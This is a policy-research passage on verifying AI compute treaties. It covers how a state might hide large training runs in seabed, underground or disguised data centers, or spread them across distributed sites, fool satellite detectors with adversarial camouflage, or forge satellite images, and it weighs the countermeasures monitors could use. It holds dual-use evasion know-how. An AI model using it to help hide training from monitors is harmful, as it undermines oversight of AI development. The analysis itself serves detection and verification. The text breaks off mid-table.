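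However, generators leave their own traces. A diesel plant that turned 40% of its fuel energy into electricity would burn about 60,000 liters a day to supply 10 megawatts, or about two tanker truckloads. A gas plant would need a pipeline or regular deliveries of liquefied gas. Either would have exhaust stacks, like the turbines that observers counted at Colossus. The generators would release about 15 megawatts of heat on top of the 10 megawatts from the chips, so the site would give off two and a half times as much heat as one powered by the grid.

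A small nuclear reactor would avoid the exhaust and the fuel trucks. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state could covertly supply hundreds of megawatts to a forbidden training run, though not easily. Few states build such reactors, and a reactor releases more heat than electricity.

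### Data centers on the seabed

Water is the obvious place to release that much heat. James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser examined this option in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, using a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents as their test case. They estimated that it would need about 150 megawatts, because the servers and network use roughly as much electricity as the chips, and they allowed up to 200 megawatts for denser hardware.

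Supplying the power would not be a problem, since submarine cables routinely carry gigawatts. Cooling would be easier than on land. In the first phase of Project Natick, an underwater experiment that Microsoft ran intermittently from 2015 to 2020, cooling took only 3% of the facility's power.

Underwater data centers have so far been small. Natick's larger capsule drew 240 kilowatts and contained no graphics chips. Teague and colleagues assume 75 to 100 sealed pods of two megawatts each, which they acknowledge is more per pod than anyone has verifiably run underwater. A partly submerged data center off Shanghai was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

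**Maintenance** is the main obstacle. Natick's underwater servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of servers on land, probably because the capsule contained dry nitrogen and no people. But AI training depends on thousands of optical connections, and nitrogen does not stop those from failing. Technicians fix them by cleaning fibers or by unplugging parts and plugging them back in. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour. A state could install spare equipment and route around the failures, but the spares would add cost and the run would still fall behind schedule.

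**Heat** would give away such a site only in calm water. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming by dividing the heat by the water available to absorb it:

Warming = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

The estimate for a lake or sheltered inlet assumes a current of 0.005 meters per second, a cluster 300 meters wide, and mixing through the full 35-meter depth. At those values, 52.5 cubic meters of water pass the cluster each second. Warming a cubic meter of fresh water by 1°C takes 4.18 megajoules, so warming the whole flow by 1°C takes about 219 megawatts. The cluster's 150 megawatts would therefore warm it by about 0.68°C. In summer, when warm water floats on cold and only the top 10 meters mix, the cluster would warm the flow by 2.4°C.

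Sea surface temperature naturally varies by about 0.3 to 0.5°C even in steadier regions, so the calm-water site could stand out. A site on an open coast would not, because a current of at least 0.17 meters per second would keep the warming from 200 megawatts below 0.3°C even in a cluster just 100 meters wide, and coastal currents are usually faster than that. These order-of-magnitude estimates assume even mixing and a very large site. A 15-megawatt cluster occupying the same width of calm water would cause only 0.07°C of warming, which natural variation would hide.

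Available satellites are poorly suited to measuring such differences. The pods would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares, or roughly two to nine Landsat thermal pixels. HotSat-2 has much smaller pixels but lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to correct sea temperature readings for water vapor in the air.

**Sound** carries further. Transformers in the pods would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that the kind of floating microphone navies use to detect submarines could pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. That range is less than the 22-kilometer width of the territorial sea, so a foreign monitor would probably need to enter the other state's waters secretly unless the treaty provided for seabed sensors. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms make the same hum, so someone would still have to examine the seabed with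 sonar to learn what was there.

The best chance of detecting the data center is during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. Cable ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has turned off its transmitter. The steel pods would probably come from shipyards that have built submarines, and satellites can watch those shipyards too. These methods would miss a cable that a state laid before monitoring began, or one that appeared to serve a wind farm, though repair ships might still reveal the site later.

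Teague and colleagues think such a data center would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost or speed, and they expect a state to prefer a mine or an ordinary industrial building.

### Underground halls and ordinary buildings

Both alternatives solve the maintenance problem, because technicians can walk in. They differ in when a monitor has the best chance of noticing them.

An underground site is easiest to detect during construction. Digging a hall with a floor area of 2,000 square meters and a height of six meters would produce at least 12,000 cubic meters of rock, or 1,200 truckloads of ten cubic meters each. Teague and colleagues suggest that a state could disguise the digging as mining or civil engineering, or avoid most of it by using an existing mine. Intelligence agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these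 methods can distinguish a data center from other underground facilities.

The heat also has to come out somewhere. Removing 10 megawatts with air that warms by 20°C would require large vents and fans that move about 400 cubic meters of air every second. Water could carry the same heat in a much smaller flow, but an outlet into a river or lake would leave a warm patch. Thermal satellites could look for either sign near a suspect mine. Sensors on the ground might pick up vibration from pumps and fans, although Koopmanschap and Barten note that damping could defeat them and that they have to be close to the site. Because of this short range, they can help confirm a suspicion about a particular site but can't be used to search a whole country.

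Some underground data centers are legitimate. In *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (2026), the trade journalist Rich Miller describes them as an expensive niche that has attracted new interest since drone strikes hit several Amazon data centers. If more companies start building them for protection, monitors will have more legitimate bunkers to rule out, and a state hiding a data center underground will have a plausible explanation for the bunker.

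A data center disguised as a factory needs much less construction than one under rock or water, and Teague and colleagues consider it the easiest kind to build secretly. Equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments, and workers at a factory don't look unusual. Once running, though, it may be easier to find than the other two, because its cooling equipment is outdoors, its heat reaches the open air, and its neighbors can see who comes and goes. This ranking is a brief judgment at the end of a study that analyzed only underwater sites in detail.

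Purchases could expose either kind of site. A data center needs transformers, switches, chillers and backup power as well as chips, and some orders would look out of place, such as 10 megawatts of cooling for a small furniture factory. Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' public statements and private records could help reveal hidden data centers, but they expect inspectors to struggle against a site with strong operational security. A state that makes its own equipment would also leave fewer records abroad.

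### What AI could change

Besides producing false paperwork, AI could compare sites, schedule deliveries and design a cooling system that resembles a factory's. It could also replace some of the engineers, planners and operators, so fewer people could tell a journalist or a foreign government about the project. Scher and Thiergart imagine a secret state operation with the labor of 100,000 AI systems at or above the level of human experts, whereas today's most ambitious cyber operations might have the equivalent of 1,000 people. They doubt that verification methods designed now would still work against superintelligent AI, which might find new ways to make chips outside the monitored supply chain.

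These are forecasts, and no one has measured how much AI reduces the staff of a covert project. Much of the remaining work is manual, such as pouring foundations, installing chillers and replacing failed parts. The objection to seabed sites depends on how much hands-on maintenance large training runs currently need, so it would be much weaker if robots could do the repairs.

Better planning with AI can change where a data center's heat goes, how widely it spreads and what it resembles, but it cannot remove the heat. AI could reduce the amount of heat by designing more efficient chips or algorithms, so that the same training run needed less electricity. That would help a hider more than any disguise, because a smaller site leaves less of every kind of trace.

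### Many small sites instead of one

A state can also make each site smaller by dividing the work. Twenty of the 5,000-chip data centers that Scher and Thiergart worry about could work together as one 100,000-chip cluster. Each data center would draw about 6 megawatts, as much power as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state with the chips could hide each data center and would accept a training run that cost, for example, 30% more.

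Until recently, slow connections made this impractical. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the model after every step, over links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. A family of methods called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes these exchanges much less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends out only the total change. The average of all the sites' changes updates the shared model. With 20 steps between exchanges, the sites communicate one-twentieth as often, and compressing each message reduces the traffic further.

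Early results for distributed training are good but limited. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that experiments with up to eight copies of a model matched ordinary training in how well the model predicted text, but that researchers have rarely tested how such models perform after fine-tuning. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the methods tolerate sites dropping in and out. It also reports that they work better as models get larger, which suggests that distributed training could keep up as AI companies build bigger models.

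Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled how a developer could evade the strictest draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, in about two years. Every site stays within the limit of 16 H100-equivalents and has an ordinary home internet connection. Rahman found that unregistered hardware costing under $2 million could exceed the treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP would take about $31 million, and 10²⁶ about $3.8 billion.

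The cost rises much faster than the computation because larger networks use their computation less efficiently. Copies of the model that train separately diverge, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. In the model, a network of 34 sites gets the benefit of only 37% of its computation. Small sites also have too little memory for a large AI model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. After correcting for this, the $3.8 billion run would produce a model about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run would exceed a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP without reaching the capability that the limit was meant to control. Rahman thinks the correction is too large in milder cases, because developers often choose smaller models that are cheaper to use.

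The largest figures are the least certain because the main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Rahman extends them to as many as 250 times more copies. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of the strictest treaty's limit. Reaching that limit would be a small step from there, but 10²⁶ FLOP is about 200 times what Covenant-72B used.

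Splitting the hardware across more sites makes each site harder to detect but gives monitors more chances to find one. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery, monitors would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. More sites also need more people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them could report the project. This protection is weak at the strictest limit because two small sites are enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in Rahman's model.

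Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
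| Registration of sites by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

None of these measures rates above medium against a state. Whistleblower programs drop from high to low because one country's rewards and legal protections are hard to extend to people inside another country's secret project. Internet monitoring fails against both kinds of actor because the traffic is encrypted and fairly small. Rahman estimates that the memory rule would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP model by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for the same quality, though it would not stop anyone.

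*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also cites the skeptic Mueller, who argues that controlling AI computation is unrealistic because it would mean controlling distributed computing in general. Rahman is more hopeful and expects a combination of chip registries, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work to make distributed training networks detectable again. Financial investigators could look for the purchases, and one discovered site might contain evidence of the others. Inspectors would then need to visit the suspected sites at the same time, because training with newer methods can continue after some sites are lost.

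## Experiments on camouflage against image-recognition software

A state might leave a data center visible to satellites and try to fool the software that monitors would use to search the images, instead of burying the data center or dividing it among many sites.

A hider could try to fool image-recognition software with an adversarial pattern, a computer-designed arrangement of colors and shapes that can be painted on a surface or printed and stuck on. In most experiments, researchers have tried to hide cars, aircraft or people. The patterns often work very well when researchers edit them into an image, but much less reliably when researchers print them and take new photographs. None of the experiments described here involved hiding a data center.

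### Why a pattern can make software miss an object

An object detector is a neural network trained on thousands of labeled pictures. It gives each part of a new picture a confidence score between 0 and 1 for objects such as cars and airplanes, and reports an object if its score passes a threshold, often 0.5. The score depends on the colors, edges and textures that tended to appear with the object in the training pictures, and some of these mean nothing to a person. The right pattern on a car's roof can therefore push the score below the threshold, even though a person would still see a car.

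Researchers often use white-box attacks, in which they have a copy of the detector and can calculate how each change to the pattern would affect the score. In a black-box attack, they see only the detector's output, or have no access to it and must develop the pattern on a different detector. A state hiding a data center would probably have no access, because intelligence agencies do not share their software or let outsiders test it. The state could build a substitute from public satellite images, but it would not find out whether the pattern had worked on the real detector.

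### Results on cars and aircraft

Some of the highest success rates come from digital tests. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) added small squares of plain color to 407 aircraft in 100 overhead images, where each aircraft was roughly 30 to 300 pixels across. Three detectors missed between 1% and 5% of the aircraft without the squares and between 71% and 95% with them. This was a black-box attack, but it required a great many queries to the detector and different squares for each aircraft in each image. In a much smaller physical test, the researchers stuck colored paper on four metal model aircraft and photographed them with a fixed camera from a fixed angle, and the detector missed all four.

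In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) covered a 1:24 scale model car with printed camouflage. They took about 1,200 photographs from 20 to 50 centimeters away, equivalent to 5 to 12 meters from a real car. They measured the detector's average precision, which is 100% if it finds every object and raises no false alarms. The camouflage cut this from 91% to 28%.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) studied full-size cars seen from above. In images taken from a height of about 40 meters, editing a computed pattern onto the roof cut average precision from 56% to 6%. A random pattern cut it to 20%, so nearly three-quarters of the loss came from covering the roof with any pattern.

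Woo and Lee's outdoor figures come from photographs of cars with printed patterns, taken from 40 and 60 meters. Depending on the car, the light and the pattern's position, the detector's average confidence was between 20% and 75% of its value for bare cars. If a bare car scored 0.9, the same car with a pattern would score between 0.18 and 0.67, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it at the lowest score but still report it at the highest. Woo and Lee credit these measurements to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

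The best place for the pattern also changed between edited images and a real street, so a hider who relied on digital tests would have chosen the weaker method. In edited images, strips on the ground around the car reduced the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for a pattern on the roof. On a real street, the strips reduced it by only 25% or 57%, while the roof pattern reduced it by 66% to 80%. Woo and Lee suggest that changes in viewpoint and small placement errors disturbed the alignment between the strips and the car.

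### What is lost between simulation and the physical world

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports another outdoor experiment, in which printed patterns proved "entirely ineffective". The researchers, most of them at the RAND Corporation, filmed a Jeep with the patterns in the California desert, mostly from a drone 120 meters up. Glare and dust changed the patterns' appearance, and trees sometimes blocked the view. The researchers caution that they tried only a few of the possible settings and judged some of the results by eye.

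Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) examined the causes separately in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They tested a two-meter pattern on a truck and two pickups in a simulated city, where they knew the camera's exact position.

The researchers first measured the limits of printing. They printed a chart of 216 colors, scanned it, and found the printed colors about 46% less vivid than the ones they had requested. They then restricted the pattern to colors the printer could produce. The printable version worked better than the original against three of six segmentation programs, which label every pixel instead of drawing a box around each object, so dull ink is not the main obstacle. But when the researchers also limited the pattern's fine detail and required it to resemble an ordinary design, its success rate against one program fell from 4.2%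 to 0.1%. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) similarly reports that the more practical a disguise is to make, the less well it works.

Distance mattered more. With the camera almost directly overhead, the pattern fooled one segmentation program 69% of the time from 19 to 30 meters, but only 4% of the time from 50 to 63 meters. As the camera rises, each pixel averages the light from a larger area, so fine details disappear. Success also fell as the camera tilted, from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

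The time of day made less difference in the simulation, where success ranged from 11% to 17%. It may matter more for real materials. In the model-car experiment, one older camouflage design cut average precision to 23% in normal light but only to 82% in low light. Results for the design that Lou and colleagues developed varied less, from 18% to 36%.

Color changes may be a problem for a pattern that has to last for years. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested military-style patterns digitally against software that detects people. Changing the patterns' color palette largely removed their effect, even though the shapes stayed the same. Paint on a roof fades and gets dirty, but the study did not test how much fading a pattern could tolerate.

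A pattern also has to work in photographs that haven't been taken yet. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, and these patterns made the software miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered. A single pattern designed to work on every vehicle and from every position made it miss only 6.5%. Guo and colleagues also computed their squares separately for each image, which helps explain the high success rates for aircraft.

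The simulated pattern did very little against ordinary object detectors. Four detectors missed 3% to 7% of vehicles carrying the pattern and 1% to 5% of vehicles carrying a plain design of the same size. The pattern raised the miss rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over the plain design, even for the detector that the researchers had used to develop the pattern.

The researchers also printed the pattern and photographed it on die-cast model vehicles. In the 21 comparisons that matched the simulated altitudes, the detector never missed a vehicle. With so few trials, the pattern's true success rate could be as high as 13%, which is above the 12% predicted by the simulation. The experiment therefore cannot show how much effectiveness the pattern lost in printing, and the researchers warn against applying it to full-size vehicles outdoors.

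| Study | Target and distance | Type of test | Without the computed pattern | With the computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Aircraft in overhead images | Digital | 1–5% missed | 71–95% missed |
| Woo and Lee | Cars from about 40 meters | Digital | Average precision 56%, or 20% with a random pattern | Average precision 6% |
| Du and colleagues, as given by Woo and Lee | Cars from 40 to 60 meters | Outdoors, full size | Normal confidence | 20–75% of normal confidence |
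| Shrestha and colleagues | Vehicles from 19 to 63 meters | Simulation | 1–5% missed with a plain design | 3–7% missed |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Die-cast vehicles, equivalent to 21 to 49 meters | Printed, scale model | 0 of 21 missed | 0 of 21 missed |
| Lou and colleagues | Model car, equivalent to 5 to 12 meters | Printed, scale model | Average precision 91% | Average precision 28% |

### From cars to data centers

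The size of a pixel on the ground matters more than the satellite's distance of hundreds of kilometers. In an image with 30-centimeter pixels, a car covers about 90 pixels, which leaves little room for a pattern. A 2,000-square-meter building, which might hold 10,000 H100-equivalents, covers more than 22,000 pixels.

A pattern on that building could therefore be much larger. It would have to be about 7 meters across to appear as detailed in the satellite image as the two-meter pattern did from 60 meters, where the two-meter pattern nearly always failed. It would have to be about 17 meters across to match the view from 25 meters, where the two-meter pattern usually worked, and that would still fit on the roof. In a coarser Sentinel-2 image, the whole building covers only 20 pixels, too few to show much of a pattern.

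A building also stays in one place, so a hider could design the pattern for that roof and its surroundings. The results for single images suggest this would help. But the sunlight, season and satellite's angle would still change, and a roof pattern would not remove the cooling units, generators and substation that identify a data center.

Few tests involve buildings. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) describes an attack on software that compares two images of the same place and labels what has changed. The attack altered the image files, not anything on the ground. It badly corrupted the labels, but the software could still locate the changes comparatively well. The paper also cites an earlier study of patches, designed for physical use, against software that detects changes to buildings. That study found that altering just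 one of the two images could spoil the comparison. It is more relevant to hiding construction than the tests on cars, but it covered buildings in general rather than data centers.

**Radar** attacks exist only in simulation. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated four metal reflectors on and around a military vehicle and fooled one recognition program 69% of the time. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the program but did not know the radar's viewing direction. The paper reports that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on synthetic aperture radar. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) proposes another attack, which resembles electronic jamming, but claims only "strong potential for physical realization". Radar could still be a weak point for monitors. As Lemeire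 and colleagues point out, people find radar images hard to interpret, so analysts depend more on the software and are less likely to notice an odd pattern.

**Infrared** patterns have fooled detectors in physical tests, but those tests used people and vehicles. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports that cold patches fooled pedestrian detectors in 93% of physical tests. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a patch about 1.2 meters square that hid a car from both visible-light and infrared detectors over a range of angles and distances. One 3.5-meter pixel from the thermal satellite HotSat-2 would cover more than eight times the area of that patch.

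According to *AdvDyn* (2026), heat also blurs the edges of such patterns and makes them drift. The paper proposes surfaces that use electricity to change how much thermal radiation they emit. Such a surface could make a roof look cooler without changing its temperature. It would not reduce the megawatts of heat leaving through the chillers, which an analyst could notice without recognition software.

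### How monitors could respond

One defense is adversarial training, in which developers add images containing the camouflage patterns to the training data so that the detector learns to recognize the object anyway. Woo and Lee recommend doing this with patterns in physically realistic positions but did not test it, and Shrestha and colleagues did not test any defenses. Neither study therefore shows how much less effective the camouflage would be against a better-trained detector.

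Another approach is to look for the pattern itself. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) trained a second detector on satellite images with ten known patterns pasted in. The detector's F1 score was 0.999, meaning it found nearly all the patterns with almost no false alarms. The test was easy because the detector had seen the same ten patterns in training. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that smooth patterns in printable colors may be harder to detect, but they did not test this.

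Using several different detectors is more promising, because a site then has to fool even the most resistant one. In digital tests by Lou and colleagues, the camouflage cut average precision from 53% to 2% for the detector it was designed against. For two newer models trained on much broader collections of images, average precision fell only from 90% to 74% and from 94% to 67%. The simulated vehicle pattern made one segmentation program fail on 77% of the vehicles and another on only 2%. Yu and colleagues also found that attacks on one change-detection model worked poorly on others. However, each extra detector adds its own false alarms.

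Repeated images help monitors partly because a camouflage pattern has to fool the software in every one. If a pattern fooled the software in 90% of images, and the failures were independent, it would have only a 35% chance of fooling it in all ten of ten images. In practice the chance would be higher, because the same pattern on the same roof tends to succeed or fail in similar images. Ten images from different angles, seasons and sensors would therefore be more useful than ten taken under the same conditions.

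The second is that the images include the construction period. A roof pattern cannot hide bulldozers clearing the land before the roof is built. Monitors can also keep old images, which the hider cannot alter, and examine them again with newer software. A pattern painted this year might therefore have to fool detectors that do not exist yet.

Human analysts would notice many of these patterns in visible light because they are often conspicuous, though the experiments measured only the software's performance. The larger problem is that analysts may never see the image. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* notes that military detectors are often the first stage of a chain that alerts human operators. Analysts could check a random sample of the images that the software rejected, but a 1% sample would have only a 1% chance of including any particular hidden site.

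### Searching a country and examining one site

An adversarial pattern is most useful against an automated search of a whole country, where a low score can keep a building off the list that analysts check. It loses most of its value once monitors suspect a particular site. If a chip shipment, a power record or an informant points to the building, an analyst can examine the image directly, whatever its score. Monitors can then order sharper images, compare them with older ones, and look for heat and deliveries. At that stage, a strange pattern on the roof would make them more suspicious.

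Hartnett and colleagues argue that a camouflage pattern is worth using only if it works better than simpler methods, such as covering the object. For a data center, the simpler method is to make it look like an ordinary industrial building. That disguise could fool both software and people, and the hider would not need to know which detector the monitors use.

A small site may not need a pattern, since Clymer's classifier missed the data centers below 10 megawatts even though they were not disguised. People can recognize the cooling equipment at larger sites once they look. Patterns would therefore matter mainly for a large site that monitors had no other reason to examine.

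A hider could also use patterns to make software flag innocent buildings. Hartnett and colleagues included such decoys among the possible goals of an attack. The aim would be to waste analysts' time, so the decoys would not have to survive close study. But each one would need a large pattern on a real roof, and once analysts had recognized a few, they could search for the rest.

The attacks in these experiments succeeded most often on edited image files, where glare, printing and distance did not interfere. A state that could alter the images before the monitors analyzed them might achieve similar success rates without painting anything. Hartnett and colleagues think that an intruder in a monitor's network could usually do worse damage in other ways. They consider the attack more realistic when one organization collects the images and sends them to another for analysis, since an intruder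 could change them in transit.

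## Fabricated and altered satellite images

Removing a building from an image file is much easier than hiding the building itself. But the forger must either reach the file before the monitors analyze it or get someone to trust a false copy. How hard that is depends on who handles the image between the satellite and the viewer.

### From the satellite to the public

A satellite radios its measurements to a ground station, where software corrects distortions and matches the picture to map coordinates. The satellite's owner, a government or a company, stores the result in an archive. An analyst obtains a copy and interprets it, and the public may see a cropped and labeled version.

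An outsider would struggle to insert a forgery at the start of this path, because they would have to take control of the satellite or break the encryption on its radio link. An employee or intruder at the ground station could do more damage, because nobody else has a copy to compare against yet. Intruders could also insert a forgery when one organization sends files to another, or by breaking into an analyst's archive.

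A company that sells images can alter them itself, and its government may require it to. In 2013, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that an aerial image bought from a vendor falsely showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area at Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands (Strick, 2026, *OSINT Field Notes #13*). The Federation's *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities* links the alteration to an old Dutch law that makes Dutch companies obscure military and royal sites.

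Satellite images are easiest to forge once they are public, because anyone can copy a picture from an online map, edit it, and post it as new. Most known fakes are of this kind.

A state with its own satellites chooses when to take an image, receives it directly, and keeps the original. A forger would have to infiltrate the state's intelligence service to deceive its analysts with a fake image. An international agency that buys images also has to trust the vendors, their employees and their home governments. A third country may see only what the accuser publishes and what the accused state offers in reply, and either could be lying.

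Altered images could also mislead researchers who use public maps. Epoch AI found Amazon's Mississippi site by looking for cleared land on Google Earth. If the map had instead shown forest copied from elsewhere, the researchers would have had little reason to buy a sharper image.

### Copied trees on a Russian map

In August 2026, the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Yandex, whose online maps are the most widely used in Russia, had digitally covered a military site near the Kronstadt naval base with copied pieces of forest. According to Meduza's *Yandex digitally added forest to maps to hide Russian military sites* (2026), Yandex had previously only blurred such sites. Yle identified the site as a missile position, while The Insider calls it an electronic warfare base.

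The edit was easy to spot because it repeated the same patches of trees. Strick then compared the area with Google Earth and an archive of older map images from the American company Esri, and found buildings and paved ground where Yandex showed forest. A Finnish military analyst called the concealment careless and self-defeating, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s most-used map app is erasing a Baltic missile site*.

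Strick notes that a more careful edit, perhaps made with generative AI, would be harder to recognize from the picture alone. Comparing the picture with other companies' images would still have exposed the edit, because Yandex cannot change those images. Russia can compel Yandex to alter its maps, as in 2024, when a Russian court ordered the company to hide an oil refinery in Ryazan that Ukrainian drones had attacked. Altering every foreign provider's images would require the providers' cooperation or a series of successful break-ins.

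Another provider may also have obscured the site. Strick found copied forest over a military area in Seoul on Naver Maps, a South Korean service. Google Earth had blurred the same area, but Esri's archive showed its buildings and roads.

A difference between two satellite images can mean that someone edited one of them or that the place changed between the dates they were taken. For example, Google, Apple and Microsoft maps show the Kronstadt missile batteries in images from before April 2026 but not in later ones, and Yle suggested that the mobile launchers had moved. This is less of a problem for data centers, which stay in one place.

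Altering satellite images can help monitors by marking the places that a government considers sensitive. A joint investigation by northern European media counted 119 blurred sites in western Russia. Software could compare two providers' maps of a country square by square and list the mismatches, although seasonal changes and ordinary construction would cause many of them. A state hiding one data center might be safer leaving its image unaltered, since thousands of other buildings have similar roofs.

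### Fake images in the 2026 Iran war

In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, the state-aligned newspaper Tehran Times posted two images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the first image to a Google Earth picture from February 2025 of an American naval base in Bahrain. The second was AI-generated. Taipei Times (2026) reported that some buildings changed shape between the two images, while a row of cars stayed in exactly the same places. The post had more than 950,000 views, according to DW.

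Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain. Images from the satellite companies Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage there, but not the damage in the fake. A claim can therefore be true even if an image used to support it is forged. In a treaty dispute, someone might circulate a crude fake of a real hidden data center, and exposing it could make people doubt genuine images of the same place.

An account on X used the logo of MizarVision, a Shanghai firm that analyzes satellite images, to lend credibility to a forged black-and-white picture of burning oil tanks at a refinery in Qatar. The tanks matched the real site, but the smoke plumes were nearly identical to one another. MizarVision said it had no connection to any such account.

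False images can also reach customers through a supplier they already trust. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, describe how AI-generated pictures of Iran reached international newsrooms, including DW's, through the photo agency SalamPix. The pictures they describe were not satellite images, but a monitoring agency that bought satellite images through a reseller would face the same risk.

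The New York Times identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos of all kinds during the first two weeks of the war, according to The Decoder. DW reports that fabricated images partly filled the gap left by satellite companies' wartime limits on high-resolution images. A company with a recent image of a site could quickly show whether a picture was real. Vantor, another satellite company, used its own image to disprove pictures of a burning airport terminal in Niger.

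These fakes worked on social media, where people rarely check the original, but they aren't evidence that a forged image could fool a government analyst. People were forging such images long before these examples. In 2014, Russian state television broadcast a fabricated image of a fighter jet firing at Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which had been shot down over Ukraine, and analysts quickly exposed it. AI now lets people make such forgeries faster and without editing skills.

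### Google Earth's image generator

For one day in the summer of 2026, anyone could make a fabricated or altered satellite image inside Google Earth. On July 30, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026) announced a "create image" button that combined the service's satellite, aerial and 3D pictures with Google's image generator. Users zoomed in on a place and typed a description of what to show there. Google's examples included ancient Pompeii and a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo.

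Researchers immediately tested whether Google's tool would make deceptive images. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that Henk van Ess, an expert on digital investigations, asked for images including a nuclear plant in Iran and a bombed hospital in Gaza, and the tool refused none of his requests. Matt Korda's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, shows a convincing fake Russian missile silo that the tool placed beside a real one. The tool could presumably also add a row of cooling towers to an image of a warehouse to make it look like a data center.

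The critics objected mainly that journalists and investigators use Google Earth to check other images. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies pictures from conflicts, had already seen people use the AI tool to invent military positions and relabel buildings as schools, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026).

Google replied that its policies prohibited misleading uses and that every generated image carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that its other tools can read. It also said that generated images never appeared to other users in the ordinary Google Earth view, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). On July 31, the company withdrew the feature while it worked on "stronger guardrails".

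Google's point about the ordinary view is strong, because the underlying map remained intact and anyone who opened the same location could see that the silo was not there. The SynthID watermark is weaker protection. Journalists at the news agency AFP found it in one fake from the Iran war, but Korda writes that researchers soon disproved Google's assurance that users could rely on it to check images. SynthID also marks only pictures made with Google's AI. A forger can use another company's generator, so the absence of the watermark does not show that an image is real.

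### How well software detects forgeries

Researchers have trained software to recognize forged images by the traces that image generators leave, such as repeated textures, roads that end abruptly, or inconsistent shadows. *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) compared two kinds of neural network using about 134,000 real and fake overhead images from two existing collections. A convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the picture, classified 87% of the test images correctly. A vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of a picture to one another, classified 95% correctly.

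The convolutional network sometimes misclassified real images of deserts and cloudy ocean as fake because these scenes had little texture. The transformer made fewer such errors. Even so, a 5% error rate on real images would mean wrongly flagging 500 of every 10,000 as fake.

The test was also easy in that its images came from the same two collections as the training images, so the same older generators had made the fakes in both. A detector can score well on such a test by learning the quirks of those generators, which may be missing from a new generator's output.

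In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States assembled 18,410 images from six sources of real pictures and eight recent generators. They trained five detectors of fake images on some of these sources and generators, then tested them on others to measure how much unfamiliar sources and generators affect detection.

| Detector | Accuracy with familiar generators and sources | Fakes caught from new generators | Real images from new sources accepted as real |
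|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 79% | 82% |
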